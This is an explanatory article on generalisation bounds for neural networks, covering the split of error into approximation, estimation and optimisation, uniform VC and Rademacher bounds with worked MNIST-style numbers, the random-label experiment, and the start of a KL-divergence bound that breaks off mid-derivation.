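# Why uniform generalisation bounds ignore the training run, and how bounds that use the training error improve on them

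## The parts of a trained model's error

Generalisation means performing well on data that played no part in training. A neural network usually makes more mistakes on new examples than on those it trained on. A generalisation bound is a number, computed from the training data, that the error on new data will exceed only with a small probability, such as 5%. The oldest bounds, called uniform bounds, give the same number for every model that training could have produced, and for modern networks that number is usually too large to be useful. Newer bounds use the training error, the trained weights or the details of the training run. Each bound controls some part of a model's error, and these parts are easy to confuse.

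### Examples, predictors and errors

The standard setting assumes that labelled examples, each a pair of an input (an image, say) and its correct label, come from an unknown probability distribution. The training set consists of n independent draws from this distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution. Ten near-identical photographs of one shoe are not ten independent examples, and the theory does not cover a network trained on one hospital's scans and then used on another's.

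A predictor h is a fixed function from inputs to labels. A neural network with particular weights is a predictor, and changing the weights generally gives a different one. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. For classification, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is an error rate. The test error R(h), also called the risk, is the expected loss of h on a fresh example. The training error R̂(h), or empirical risk, is the average loss of h on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Many papers call this gap the generalisation error, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses that term for the largest absolute gap over a set of predictors.

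If a classifier is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error, averaged over all the training sets one might draw, equals its test error. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) states this identity and notes that it generally fails for a classifier that depends on the training data. Training produces a classifier that does depend on the data, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this dependence.

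The hypothesis class H is the set of all predictors that training could in principle return, such as every setting of the weights of one network. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the predictor in H with the lowest training error. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, from the standpoint of generalisation, "supervised deep learning is empirical risk minimization over sets of neural networks". In practice the minimisation is only approximate. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from one example or a small batch. Gradient descent cannot use the error rate itself, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes an answer, so engineers train on a smooth substitute loss and count the mistakes afterwards.

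Suppose a network with 100,000 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, is trained on 60,000 labelled images in ten classes, the dimensions of the handwritten-digit collection MNIST. The weights take up 3.2 million bits, so H is finite and contains at most 2^3,200,000 predictors. Suppose also that the owner wants a bound at 95% confidence, meaning one that holds for at least 95% of the training sets that the source might have supplied. A bound of 100% on the error rate is vacuous, because no error rate can be higher. Guessing at random among the ten classes gives an error rate of 90%.

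### The split, step by step

Let h be the trained network and h⋆ the predictor in H with the lowest test error. Let R₀ be the lowest test error that any function at all could have, inside the class or out of it. R₀ need not be zero, since some images are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. The excess risk of the trained network is R(h) − R₀. Adding and subtracting R(h⋆) breaks it in two:

R(h) − R₀ = [R(h⋆) − R₀] + [R(h) − R(h⋆)]

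The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra error that comes from restricting the search to H. It depends on the class and the distribution, not on the training data. The other bracket is the gap in error between the trained network and the best predictor in the class. This gap is called the estimation error when the trained predictor exactly minimises the training error. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the two-term version of this decomposition in the 1970s, as Brown and Ali (2024) recount in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

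The distance R(h) − R(h⋆) compares two test errors, and nobody can observe either. The way forward is to bring in the training errors of the same two predictors, again by adding and subtracting:

R(h) − R(h⋆) = [R(h) − R̂(h)] + [R̂(h) − R̂(h⋆)] + [R̂(h⋆) − R(h⋆)]

This is still an exact equality. Its three terms are the gap of the trained network, the difference in training error between the trained network and the best in class, and the negative of the gap of the best in class. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls these generalisation, optimisation and concentration, and adds approximation as a fourth.

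The predictor h⋆ depends only on the distribution, not on the training data, so the identity for fixed classifiers applies to it. Averaged over training sets, its training error equals its test error. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, average the whole expression this way, so h⋆'s reversed gap drops out. The gap of h does not average to zero, because training fits h to these particular examples.

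The optimisation error enters through the middle bracket. Let hₘ be the exact minimiser, the predictor in H with the lowest training error. Then

R̂(h) − R̂(h⋆) = [R̂(h) − R̂(hₘ)] + [R̂(hₘ) − R̂(h⋆)]

The first piece is the optimisation error, the amount by which gradient descent fell short of the lowest training error in the class. The other piece can never be positive, since by definition no predictor in H, h⋆ included, has a lower training error than hₘ. Its size is unknown, so the usual derivation simply throws it away. That is the point at which the equality becomes an inequality:

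excess risk ≤ approximation error + gap of h + optimisation error + reversed gap of h⋆

Some made-up but plausible error rates for the 60,000 images show how much goes missing.

| | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any function | | 1.0% |
| Best in the class, h⋆ | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Exact minimiser, hₘ | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Trained network, h | 0.9% | 3.2% |

The excess risk is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2%. The approximation error is 0.5%, the gap of the trained network 2.3%, the optimisation error 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4%, and the reversed gap of the best in class 0.1%. (The last figure is about what chance allows, since with 60,000 examples the training error of a fixed predictor whose test error is 1.5% has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 points.) These four terms sum to 3.3%, which is 1.1 points more than the excess risk. The extra 1.1 points are the discarded piece, the difference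 between the training errors of the best in class (1.6%) and the exact minimiser (0.5%). This difference is the amount by which the class can overfit these 60,000 examples relative to its best member.

Many treatments use a looser bound. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form, which replaces both gaps with the largest gap of any predictor in the class. The excess risk is then at most the approximation error plus the optimisation error plus twice that largest gap. In the example, the exact minimiser has a gap of 2.5%, so the bound is at least 0.5 + 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.9%, even if the largest gap is known exactly.

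### Optimisation error or training error

Sources disagree about what to call the term that training drives down. The abstract by Chen and colleagues divides the excess risk into training error and generalisation error, while their derivation has the optimisation error in the same place. The quickest way to see how the two relate is the version by Dziugaite and colleagues, who split the test error itself and not the excess risk:

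test error = lowest training error in the class + optimisation error + gap

In the example, the three terms add up to exactly 3.2% (0.5 + 0.4 + 2.3). The first two add up to the training error of the trained network, 0.9%. If the class can fit the training data exactly, the lowest training error is zero, so the training error equals the optimisation error. Large networks can often do this, even when some of the labels are wrong, which is why authors who write about them use the two terms interchangeably.

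When the class cannot fit the data exactly, replacing the optimisation error with the training error still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. Error rates are never negative, so the optimisation error is at most the training error. Using the training error of 0.9% instead of the optimisation error of 0.4% raises the bound on the excess risk from 3.3% to 3.8%. The looser bound is more practical because we can measure a network's training error, whereas the optimisation error depends on the exact minimiser, which nobody knows how to find for a neural network.

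### How good is the model, and how good could it have been?

A bound can help someone deploying a network estimate its test error, or help someone judging a learning method see how far the result falls short of the best possible. Bousquet writes these as different kinds of inequality in the lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory*. An error bound has the form R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + B, and estimates the test error from something measurable. A relative bound has the form R(h) ≤ R(h⋆) + B or R(h) ≤ R₀ + B, and compares the trained predictor with an unknown ideal.

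With the numbers above, B has to be at least 2.3% in the error bound, 1.7% in the bound relative to the best in class and 2.2% in the bound relative to the lowest possible error, R₀. Only the error bound gives the network's owner a usable number, the measured training error of 0.9% plus a bound on the gap. The owner can calculate it without knowing the approximation error or the optimisation error. A relative bound with B = 2.2% doesn't limit the test error unless R₀ is known. Someone with one trained model therefore needs a bound on that model's gap.

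Relative bounds are also harder to prove for networks as people train them, because the proof must control all the terms at once. Jiao and colleagues observe that analyses built around a class of functions often assume exact minimisation, in effect setting the optimisation error to zero. The complete analyses they review cover a special architecture of many small networks in parallel, trained by a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights inside a fixed region. Welper and Keene (2025), in *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network*, bound all three errors together for a fully connected network, but train only its second-to-last layer.

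In practice, people use rough estimates. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) describes the usual ones: the training error estimates the approximation error, and the gap between test and training error estimates the estimation error. (The paper sets R₀ to zero for simplicity, so its approximation error is the test error of the best predictor in the class.) In the example, this puts the approximation error at 0.9% when it is really 1.5%, and the estimation error at 2.3% when it is really 1.7%. Fitting lowers the training error of the predictor it returns, so these estimates make the class look better than it is and the shortage of data look worse. For a network with zero training error, the estimated approximation error is also zero, however noisy the labels.

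### Bottou and Bousquet's trade-off

The optimisation error entered learning theory in its own right with Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Their version differs from the one above in a way that causes confusion, because they measure the optimisation error in test error:

R(h) − R₀ = [R(h⋆) − R₀] + [R(hₘ) − R(h⋆)] + [R(h) − R(hₘ)]

With the same four predictors, the terms are 0.5% for approximation, 1.5% for estimation and 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2% for optimisation, which add up to 2.2%. The training run's shortfall is therefore 0.4% in training error but 0.2% in test error. In test error it can even be negative. If gradient descent had stopped at a network with a test error of 2.8%, the optimisation term would be −0.2%, and stopping short would have been an improvement. The equality is exact, but none of the three terms can be observed.

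Bottou and Bousquet observe that the training error only approximates the test error, so there is little sense in minimising it to many decimal places. Let ρ be the tolerance, the amount by which training may miss the lowest training error. For predictors that are linear in d weights, they show that the estimation and optimisation errors together are at most a constant times (ρ + √(d/n)). With 600 weights and 60,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.1. Tightening ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the bracketed sum from 0.2 to 0.11. Tightening it again to 0.001 reduces the sum by only another 0.009.

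They then treat learning as a choice of the class, the tolerance and the number of examples to use, subject to limits on the available examples and on computing time. They call a problem small-scale if the examples run out first and large-scale if the time does. In small-scale learning there is time to make the optimisation error insignificant, which leaves only the old trade-off between approximation and estimation. In large-scale learning, optimising badly on many examples can give a lower error than optimising well on few. By this definition, training the small network on the 60,000 images is a small-scale problem on present-day hardware.

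One step of full gradient descent over n examples takes n times as much computation as a step of stochastic gradient descent on one example. The number of steps needed to reach a tolerance ρ grows only with log(1/ρ) for full gradient descent and with 1/ρ for the stochastic method, but the leading term of the stochastic method's count does not depend on n. So the stochastic method becomes faster in large-scale learning, where the training set has to grow to reduce the estimation error. When the estimation error shrinks at its slowest rate, the time needed to reach an excess error of ε above the approximation error grows roughly as 1/ε² for full gradient descent and 1/ε for the stochastic method. Stochastic algorithms therefore give "the best generalization performance despite being the worst optimization algorithms". The proofs need convex losses and predictors linear in their weights, and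 they compare upper bounds, so for deep networks the result is only a suggestive analogy.

### What the sample size, the architecture and the optimiser change

Adding training data does not change the approximation error, because H and the distribution stay the same. The reversed gap of the best in class shrinks predictably, with its standard deviation halving from 0.05 points to 0.025 when there are four times as many examples. The gap of the trained network usually shrinks too, by an amount that depends on the class and the training. The lowest training error in the class tends to rise, because more examples are harder to fit. Each pass over the data also takes longer.

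The architecture fixes H and with it the approximation error. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, by setting the extra weights to zero, so widening never raises the approximation error. The textbook expectation is that widening increases the gap. At the extreme, a class of all possible functions makes the gap impossible to control (*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, 2021). On a fixed computing budget, a larger class can also mean a larger optimisation error, as Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*.

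Neural networks often do not show the expected trade-off. Dubois and colleagues estimated a four-part version of the split for 169 vision models that first learn from unlabelled images and then get a simple linear classifier on top. The approximation error was negligible, and in recent models the largest part was the linear classifier's generalisation error. Some design choices, such as using vision transformers, reduced every part. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports experiments in which both fell as fully connected networks grew wider.

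Bias and variance are not the same as approximation and estimation error, though many writers treat them as if they were. Brown and Ali prove, for a family of losses that includes the squared loss, that bias is the approximation error plus one part of the estimation error, and variance is the optimisation error plus the other part. The part in the bias can be negative, because an average of several predictors may lie outside the class and have a lower error than any predictor in it. In their experiment with regression trees, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although no tree of that size could represent the true function. The split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error holds for any loss, but the standard decomposition into bias and variance does not hold in the same form for the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes.

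The optimiser does not affect the approximation error or the gap of the best network in H. It affects the optimisation error and the gap of the trained network, since it determines which member of H training produces. The usual picture for gradient descent, as in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (2021), is that the optimisation error falls with each step while the gap grows as the weights begin to fit noise, so stopping early can give a lower test error than running to the end. Two optimisers may also reach the same training error at different weights, and one network may have a much smaller gap than the other, but a uniform bound is the same for both.

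## Bounding the whole class at once, and why the training run drops out

An error bound needs a number B that the gap will not exceed. B is easy to find when the network does not depend on the training data, and the same method, with one correction, also works for trained networks.

### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose the owner downloads a finished classifier h and runs it, for the first time, on the 60,000 labelled images. Each image produces a loss of 0 or 1. The losses are independent and each has expected value R(h), so the task is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads from 60,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average falls far below its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1 and any t > 0, the probability that R(h) − R̂(h) is t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Let δ be the probability of failure that the owner accepts, here 5%.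 Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here ln(1/δ) is ln 20, about 3.0, and 2n is 120,000, so the gap is at most 0.5%. This bound does not depend on the size of the network, so it is the same 0.5% for a classifier with a billion weights.

The same inequality justifies using a held-out test set. Keeping 10,000 images out of training gives a bound of 1.2% on the difference between the test error and the error on those images. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, grants that no bound computed from the training data will be tighter. He objects that a held-out set uses up labelled data and doesn't explain why the network does well on images outside its training set.

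### A predictor that depends on the data

Now suppose we choose h by training on those same 60,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because it needs an average of independent terms, and as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes, the training error of a predictor built from the training data is not such an average. For example, a learner could store the training images in a table, return the stored label for each of them, and return a wrong label for every other image. Its training error would be 0% and its test error close to 100%, a gap that would be extremely unlikely if the inequality applied.

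Nagarajan pictures the failure in terms of bad training sets. A training set is bad for a predictor h if h's training error on it is more than 0.5 points below h's test error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of training sets are bad for each fixed predictor. But different predictors can have different bad sets, so every training set could still be bad for the predictor that training returns on it. This happens with the lookup table.

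The repair is to ask for more. Instead of a separate 5% for each predictor, require a single 5% of training sets outside which no predictor in H has a large gap:

with probability at least 1 − δ, sup over h in H of [R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ B

The supremum (sup) is the largest value over the class, or the smallest upper bound if no predictor attains it. A uniform bound uses only the fact that the training run returned some member of H, whose gap is therefore at most the supremum of the gaps in H.

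### The price of a finite class

For one predictor, the chance of a gap of t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of |H| predictors has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−2nt²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ gives

B = √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the two-sided version, which also covers training errors that are too high and adds ln 2 to the numerator.

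The number of predictors enters B only through its logarithm, so choosing among a few of them adds little to B. For a million predictors, B is 1.2%. This is about twice the gap that chance alone could produce: if a million classifiers all guessed at random among the ten digits, the luckiest would have a training error about 0.6 points below its true error of 90%. A network's weights can represent far more than a million predictors.

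| Class | Number of predictors, at most | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.5% |
| A short list | 1,000,000 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 weights of 1 bit | 2^100,000 | 76% |
| 100,000 weights of 8 bits | 2^800,000 | 215% |
| 100,000 weights of 32 bits | 2^3,200,000 | 430% |

For the running example, ln|H| is 3.2 million times ln 2, or about 2.2 million. Dividing by 120,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 4.3, or 430%, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 100%. The owner would need 1.1 million images to bring B down to 100%, and 111 million to reach 10%. To get a bound of 10% with only 60,000 images, the model could have only about 1,700 bits, or 54 weights.

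Some of these predictors are duplicates, since reordering the hidden units of a network changes the weights but not the function. Removing the duplicates hardly tightens the bound. A network with one hidden layer and 100,000 weights has about 126 hidden units for images of 784 pixels, and the possible orderings of 126 units account for only 700 of the 3.2 million bits. The union bound loses more by adding up the chances of failure as if no two predictors ever failed together. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight give nearly the same answers and have nearly the same gap, but the sum counts both chances in full.

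### Infinite classes: counting patterns of answers

If the weights are real numbers, |H| is infinite and the formula above gives no useful bound. A bound can instead use the number of distinct ways the class can label a given set of inputs. For example, suppose each classifier in the class answers "yes" when a single measurement exceeds its threshold, and "no" otherwise. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on 60,000 different measurements they produce only 60,001 patterns of answers, out of 2^60,000 conceivable ones.

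A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on them. The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points in general position but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters is a poor guide: Zhao's example is the class that answers according to the sign of sin(ax), which has the single parameter a and infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern on well-chosen points. (These definitions are for two labels. For ten classes, the Natarajan dimension plays the same role.)

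A class with VC dimension d cannot produce every possible pattern on more than d inputs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number it can produce on n > d inputs by (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. This bound grows only polynomially in n. With d = 10 and n = 60,000, it is about 10^42 patterns, out of roughly 10^18,000 possible.

Turning this count into a bound takes an extra idea, because the test error depends on all possible inputs, not just these 60,000. Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of the same size. The proof has the following outline.

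1. If some predictor has a large gap between its test error and its training error, it probably also has a large gap between its error on the second sample and its training error. So it is enough to compare two finite samples.
2. On the 120,000 images together, the class produces only finitely many patterns, at most (2en/d)^d. Predictors with the same pattern are interchangeable.
3. Pair the images up, one from each sample, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which of the two counts as training data. This changes no probabilities. For any fixed pattern, an inequality like Hoeffding's makes a large difference between the two halves unlikely.
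4. Apply the union bound to the patterns instead of the predictors.

The result has the same form as before, with d ln(n/d) in place of ln|H| and a constant in front.

For networks whose units output only signs, Zhao bounds d by counting the patterns unit by unit, which gives at most (eN)^p on N inputs, where p is the number of weights. A shattered set needs 2^N patterns, so N cannot be much more than p log p. With 100,000 weights, the limit is about 2.25 million inputs. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Deeper networks can therefore shatter more inputs than they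 have weights. Their lower bound comes from a network that stores the labels of many inputs in the binary digits of a single weight and uses the later layers to extract the right digit for each input. A bound for the whole class has to cover this network, whether or not gradient descent would ever produce anything like it.

If the VC dimension d of the running example is as large as its number of weights, √(d/n) is 129% even without the logarithm and the constant.

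### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension is a worst case over all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity measures the class on the inputs that the owner has. Give each training example a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, by tossing a fair coin, and ask how well the losses of some predictor can line up with the signs:

R̂ad(H) = average over the signs of sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · lossᵢ(h)

The signs split the training set at random into two groups, and the sum compares the losses on the plus group with the losses on the minus group. This is step 3 of the proof above, carried out inside the one sample that exists. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H then satisfies

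R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·R̂ad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The last term is 1.7% in the running example. If the class contains a predictor for every combination of right and wrong answers on the 60,000 images, some predictor is wrong on all the plus images and right on all the minus images. The average is then ½, and twice that is 100%, so the bound is vacuous.

The complexity can be much smaller when the inputs are simple. Suppose the source supplied only 100 distinct images, each equally often and always with the same label. A predictor must give all copies of an image the same label, so even a class that can label the 100 images in every possible way has a complexity of at most 1.6%, and the bound on the gap is about 5%. A VC bound for the same class would be as large as for the 60,000 different digits.

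### The best possible rate

The 1971 argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis requires a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² to get every gap below ε. Later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed the factor ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 at an accuracy of one percentage point. The sample size that suffices in the worst case, and that some classes and distributions require, is

n of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

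Read the other way round, the gap shrinks like √(d/n). Halving it takes four times the data.

Many losses are real-valued, including the smooth substitutes that networks train on. For these, the counterpart of the VC dimension is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ. A class shatters a set of inputs at scale γ if there is a fixed threshold for each input such that, for every choice of above or below at each input, some function in the class lies at least γ/2 on the chosen side of every threshold. Variation smaller than γ does not count, so the dimension at this scale can at best guarantee a gap of γ + ε, where ε shrinks as the data grow. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ shatters nothing at scale γ, yet it contains functions that are almost 0 on the training inputs and almost γ everywhere else. Their gap is nearly γ however large the sample.

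Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) proved in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for this. The formula is the same as for two labels, but d is now the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, and the functions take values between −1 and 1. They also constructed classes that need this many examples. Earlier results had either the right sample size with a gap of Cγ + ε, for some constant C above 1, or the right gap with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size.

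Their proof approximates the class on the sample by finite lists of representative functions at finer and finer resolution, and adds up what each step from one list to the next contributes to the bound. This technique, called chaining, goes back to Dudley. Its classical form adds a term of four times the finest resolution, which leads to a gap of 4γ. Alon and colleagues choose the lists jointly, so that successive approximations to the same function come ever closer together, which reduces this term to γ. At a scale of γ = 0.05, the part of the gap that more data cannot remove drops from 0.20 to 0.05. The theorem settles the rate for whole classes, but it does not reduce the dimension d of a large network.

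### Where the training run drops out

All these bounds have the form R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + B. For a finite class, B depends on the number of predictors, the number of examples and the confidence. For a VC bound, it depends on d, n and δ. B does not depend on the weights that training returned, or on the optimiser, the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of steps. It also does not depend on what the examples contain, so 60,000 handwritten digits and 60,000 images of noise get the same B.

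Empirical Rademacher complexity is a partial exception, because it depends on the training inputs. With two labels, it does not depend on the training labels, since a random sign multiplied by a fixed label of +1 or −1 is still a random sign. It also does not depend on the training run, because the supremum is over every network in the class, including those that no run would reach. In the made-up example of the four predictors, the exact minimiser had a gap of 2.5% and the best network in the class had a gap of −0.1%. The same B has to hold for both of these networks and for one with untrained random weights.

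In a uniform bound, the guarantee on the test error is the training error plus a term B that is the same for every predictor in the class, whereas in some other bounds B shrinks with the training error. A training error of 0.9% gives a guarantee of 0.9% + B, and a training error of 30% gives 30% + B, so the predictor with the lowest training error has the lowest guarantee. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, derive empirical risk minimisation from uniform bounds in this way. When many networks fit the data equally well, the guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of them.

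B does depend on decisions the owner makes before seeing the data, such as using fewer weights or storing them in fewer bits. The owner can even choose among several architectures after training, if δ is divided among them in advance. An equal split among 100 architectures adds ln 100, about 4.6, to a numerator of 2.2 million.

### What the worst case buys

One advantage of leaving out the training run is that the guarantee holds for every optimiser, even if the owner trains a thousand times and keeps whichever network does best on the training set. Another is that the guarantee is available before training, so the owner can use it to decide how many examples to collect. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that if B is small, a bad choice of class will show up as a high training error.

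For classification with two labels, no learning method can guarantee a test error near the best in the class for every source unless the VC dimension is finite, whether or not the guarantee comes from a uniform bound. Suppose a class has VC dimension 100,000, and the source draws images uniformly from 100,000 that the class shatters. Each image has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss. Some predictor in the class makes no mistakes. But after 60,000 draws with replacement, about 55% of the images have not come up. The learner has no information about their labels, so it gets half of them wrong on average, which gives an average test error of at least 27%. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so for any number of training examples the unseen share can be as close to 100% as one likes, and the error as close to 50%.

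Conversely, if the VC dimension is finite, a uniform bound holds and empirical risk minimisation finds a predictor close to the best in the class. So with two labels, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient both for learning the class from every possible source and for uniform bounds to hold. Zhao credits the noiseless-label version to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, and notes that the result extends to noisy labels. The equivalence fails in more general learning problems, some of which are learnable without any uniform bound.

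The same example shows why a bound can be the best possible and still be useless for a given network. Some predictor in the class just described answers all the training images correctly and all the others wrongly. Its gap is 55%, so no B that holds for every source can be below 55%. B must cover every source, including a list of images with coin-toss labels, and every predictor in the class, including this one. Each requirement raises B to allow for a case that the owner does not have. Most new handwritten digits resemble some training digit and share its label, and the network that gradient descent returned has a gap of 2.3% in the running example.

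Even with the worst source, a particular learning method may do better than the worst predictor. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) compares the uniform gap, which is of order √(d/n), with the known lower limits on how far a learner must fall behind the best predictor in the class. Those limits are only of order d/n and √(R(h⋆)·d/n), where R(h⋆) is the best predictor's test error. With d = 600, n = 60,000 and R(h⋆) = 1.5%, leaving out constants, the uniform gap is 10% and the lower limits are about 1%.

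The argument does not need to bound the gap in both directions for every predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that a training error that is too high matters only for the best predictor in the class, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough to handle that case because the best predictor does not depend on the data. For all the others, only a training error that is too low can cause a problem.

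### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it widely known how loose these bounds are for real networks. The researchers trained standard image classifiers on ordinary data, then trained the same architectures on the same images with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the optimiser and its settings unchanged. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and they also used ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The results below are for training without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, three common techniques against overfitting.

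| Network and data | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 1.6 million weights, CIFAR-10 | true | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| | random | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet, 1.4 million weights, CIFAR-10 | true | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| | random | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers, 1.7 million weights, CIFAR-10 | true | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| | random | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 0.5% | 40.2% |
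| | random | 4.8% | 99.9% |

A bound that holds for every source of data must hold for images with random labels, so for the small Inception network and 50,000 examples, B must be at least about 90%. B is the same with the true labels, because the class and the number of examples are the same, although the gap is then 14%. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are no better, because a class that can fit random labels on these images can also fit random signs on them, so its complexity is close to the maximum.

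The experiments suggest that neither the difficulty of fitting noise nor the usual precautions against overfitting reliably confine gradient descent to part of the class. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and began to converge sooner on these than on real images with random labels. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with weight decay and dropout still fitted the random labels of 91% of the training images. The precautions did have some effect, since the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels. But networks trained on true labels without any precautions still had test errors far below guessing, so the precautions are not what produces the small gap between training and test error.

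Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of input values, can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. The network projects every input onto a single line so that no two inputs land on the same point. It then places one hidden unit between each pair of neighbouring points. Each unit is active only for inputs beyond its position, so the output weights can be set one after another, each chosen to fit one more input. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels this takes 120,784 weights, somewhat more than the running example has.

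The puzzle is older than the experiment, and Nagarajan traces it to papers by Breiman in 1995 and Bartlett in 1998. The experiment showed that neither the architecture nor the use of gradient descent on natural images prevents networks of this size from fitting noise, so no bound that is the same for every labelling can account for their test error. It did not settle whether a bound for a smaller set of networks, or one that uses the weights that training returned, could do so. Zhang and colleagues reissued the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. By 2025, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a refinement of the finite-class bound that gives each predictor a different penalty had produced non-vacuous guarantees for networks with millions and even billions of weights.

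## Putting the training error into the bound

A uniform bound adds the same B to the training error, whatever that error is. But 60,000 examples give a much more precise estimate of a low error rate than of one near 50%, and a bound can use this without any information about the weights. It needs only the size of the class and the number of mistakes on the training set.

### Why few mistakes are strong evidence

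If a predictor fixed in advance has test error R, its loss on a fresh example is 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise, so the loss has variance R(1 − R). The variance peaks at ¼ when R is 50% and falls to zero as R does. Over 60,000 examples, the training error has a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points if the test error is 50%, but only 0.04 if the test error is 1%.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance. With 60,000 training examples, it implies that the chance of the training error being at least one percentage point below the test error is at most e^(−12), whatever the test error. That exponent is right for a predictor with a test error of 50.5% and a training error of 49.5%. But for a predictor with a test error of 1%, a one-point gap means getting all 60,000 examples right, and the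 chance of that is 0.99^60,000, or about e^(−603).

The union bound multiplies this chance by the number of predictors. The total stays below 5% for a class of up to about 8,000 predictors if each fails with probability e^(−12), and up to about 10^260 if each fails with probability e^(−603).

### Deriving the bound

The exponent 603 is n times a quantity called the binary KL divergence, which measures how far apart two error rates q and p are:

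kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q = p and grows as the two rates separate. For q = 0 it is −ln(1 − p), which is where 0.99^60,000 comes from. When the rates are close, it is roughly (p − q)² divided by twice the variance p(1 − p), so the same gap gives a larger value when the variance is small.

Suppose the fixed predictor has test error p and makes k mistakes on n examples, and let q = k/n be less than p. Let a second, imaginary predictor have test error exactly q. A particular sequence of n outcomes with j mistakes has probability p^j(1−p)^(n−j) for the real predictor and q^j(1−q)^(n−j) for the imaginary one. When j = k, the first probability is e^(−n·kl(q‖p)) times the second. When j is smaller than k, the factor is smaller still, because p is greater than q. So the real predictor's chance of making k mistakes or fewer is at most e^(−n·kl(q‖p)) times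 the imaginary predictor's chance. Since the imaginary predictor's chance is at most 1, the real predictor's chance is at most e^(−n·kl(q‖p)).

Setting e^(−n·kl) equal to δ gives a guarantee for one predictor, kl(R̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, presents this form and credits it to Langford and to Foong and colleagues. For a finite class, the union bound divides δ among the |H| predictors. Write C for ln|H|, the size of the class in nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, and one bit is 0.69 nats). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H whose test error is above its training error satisfies

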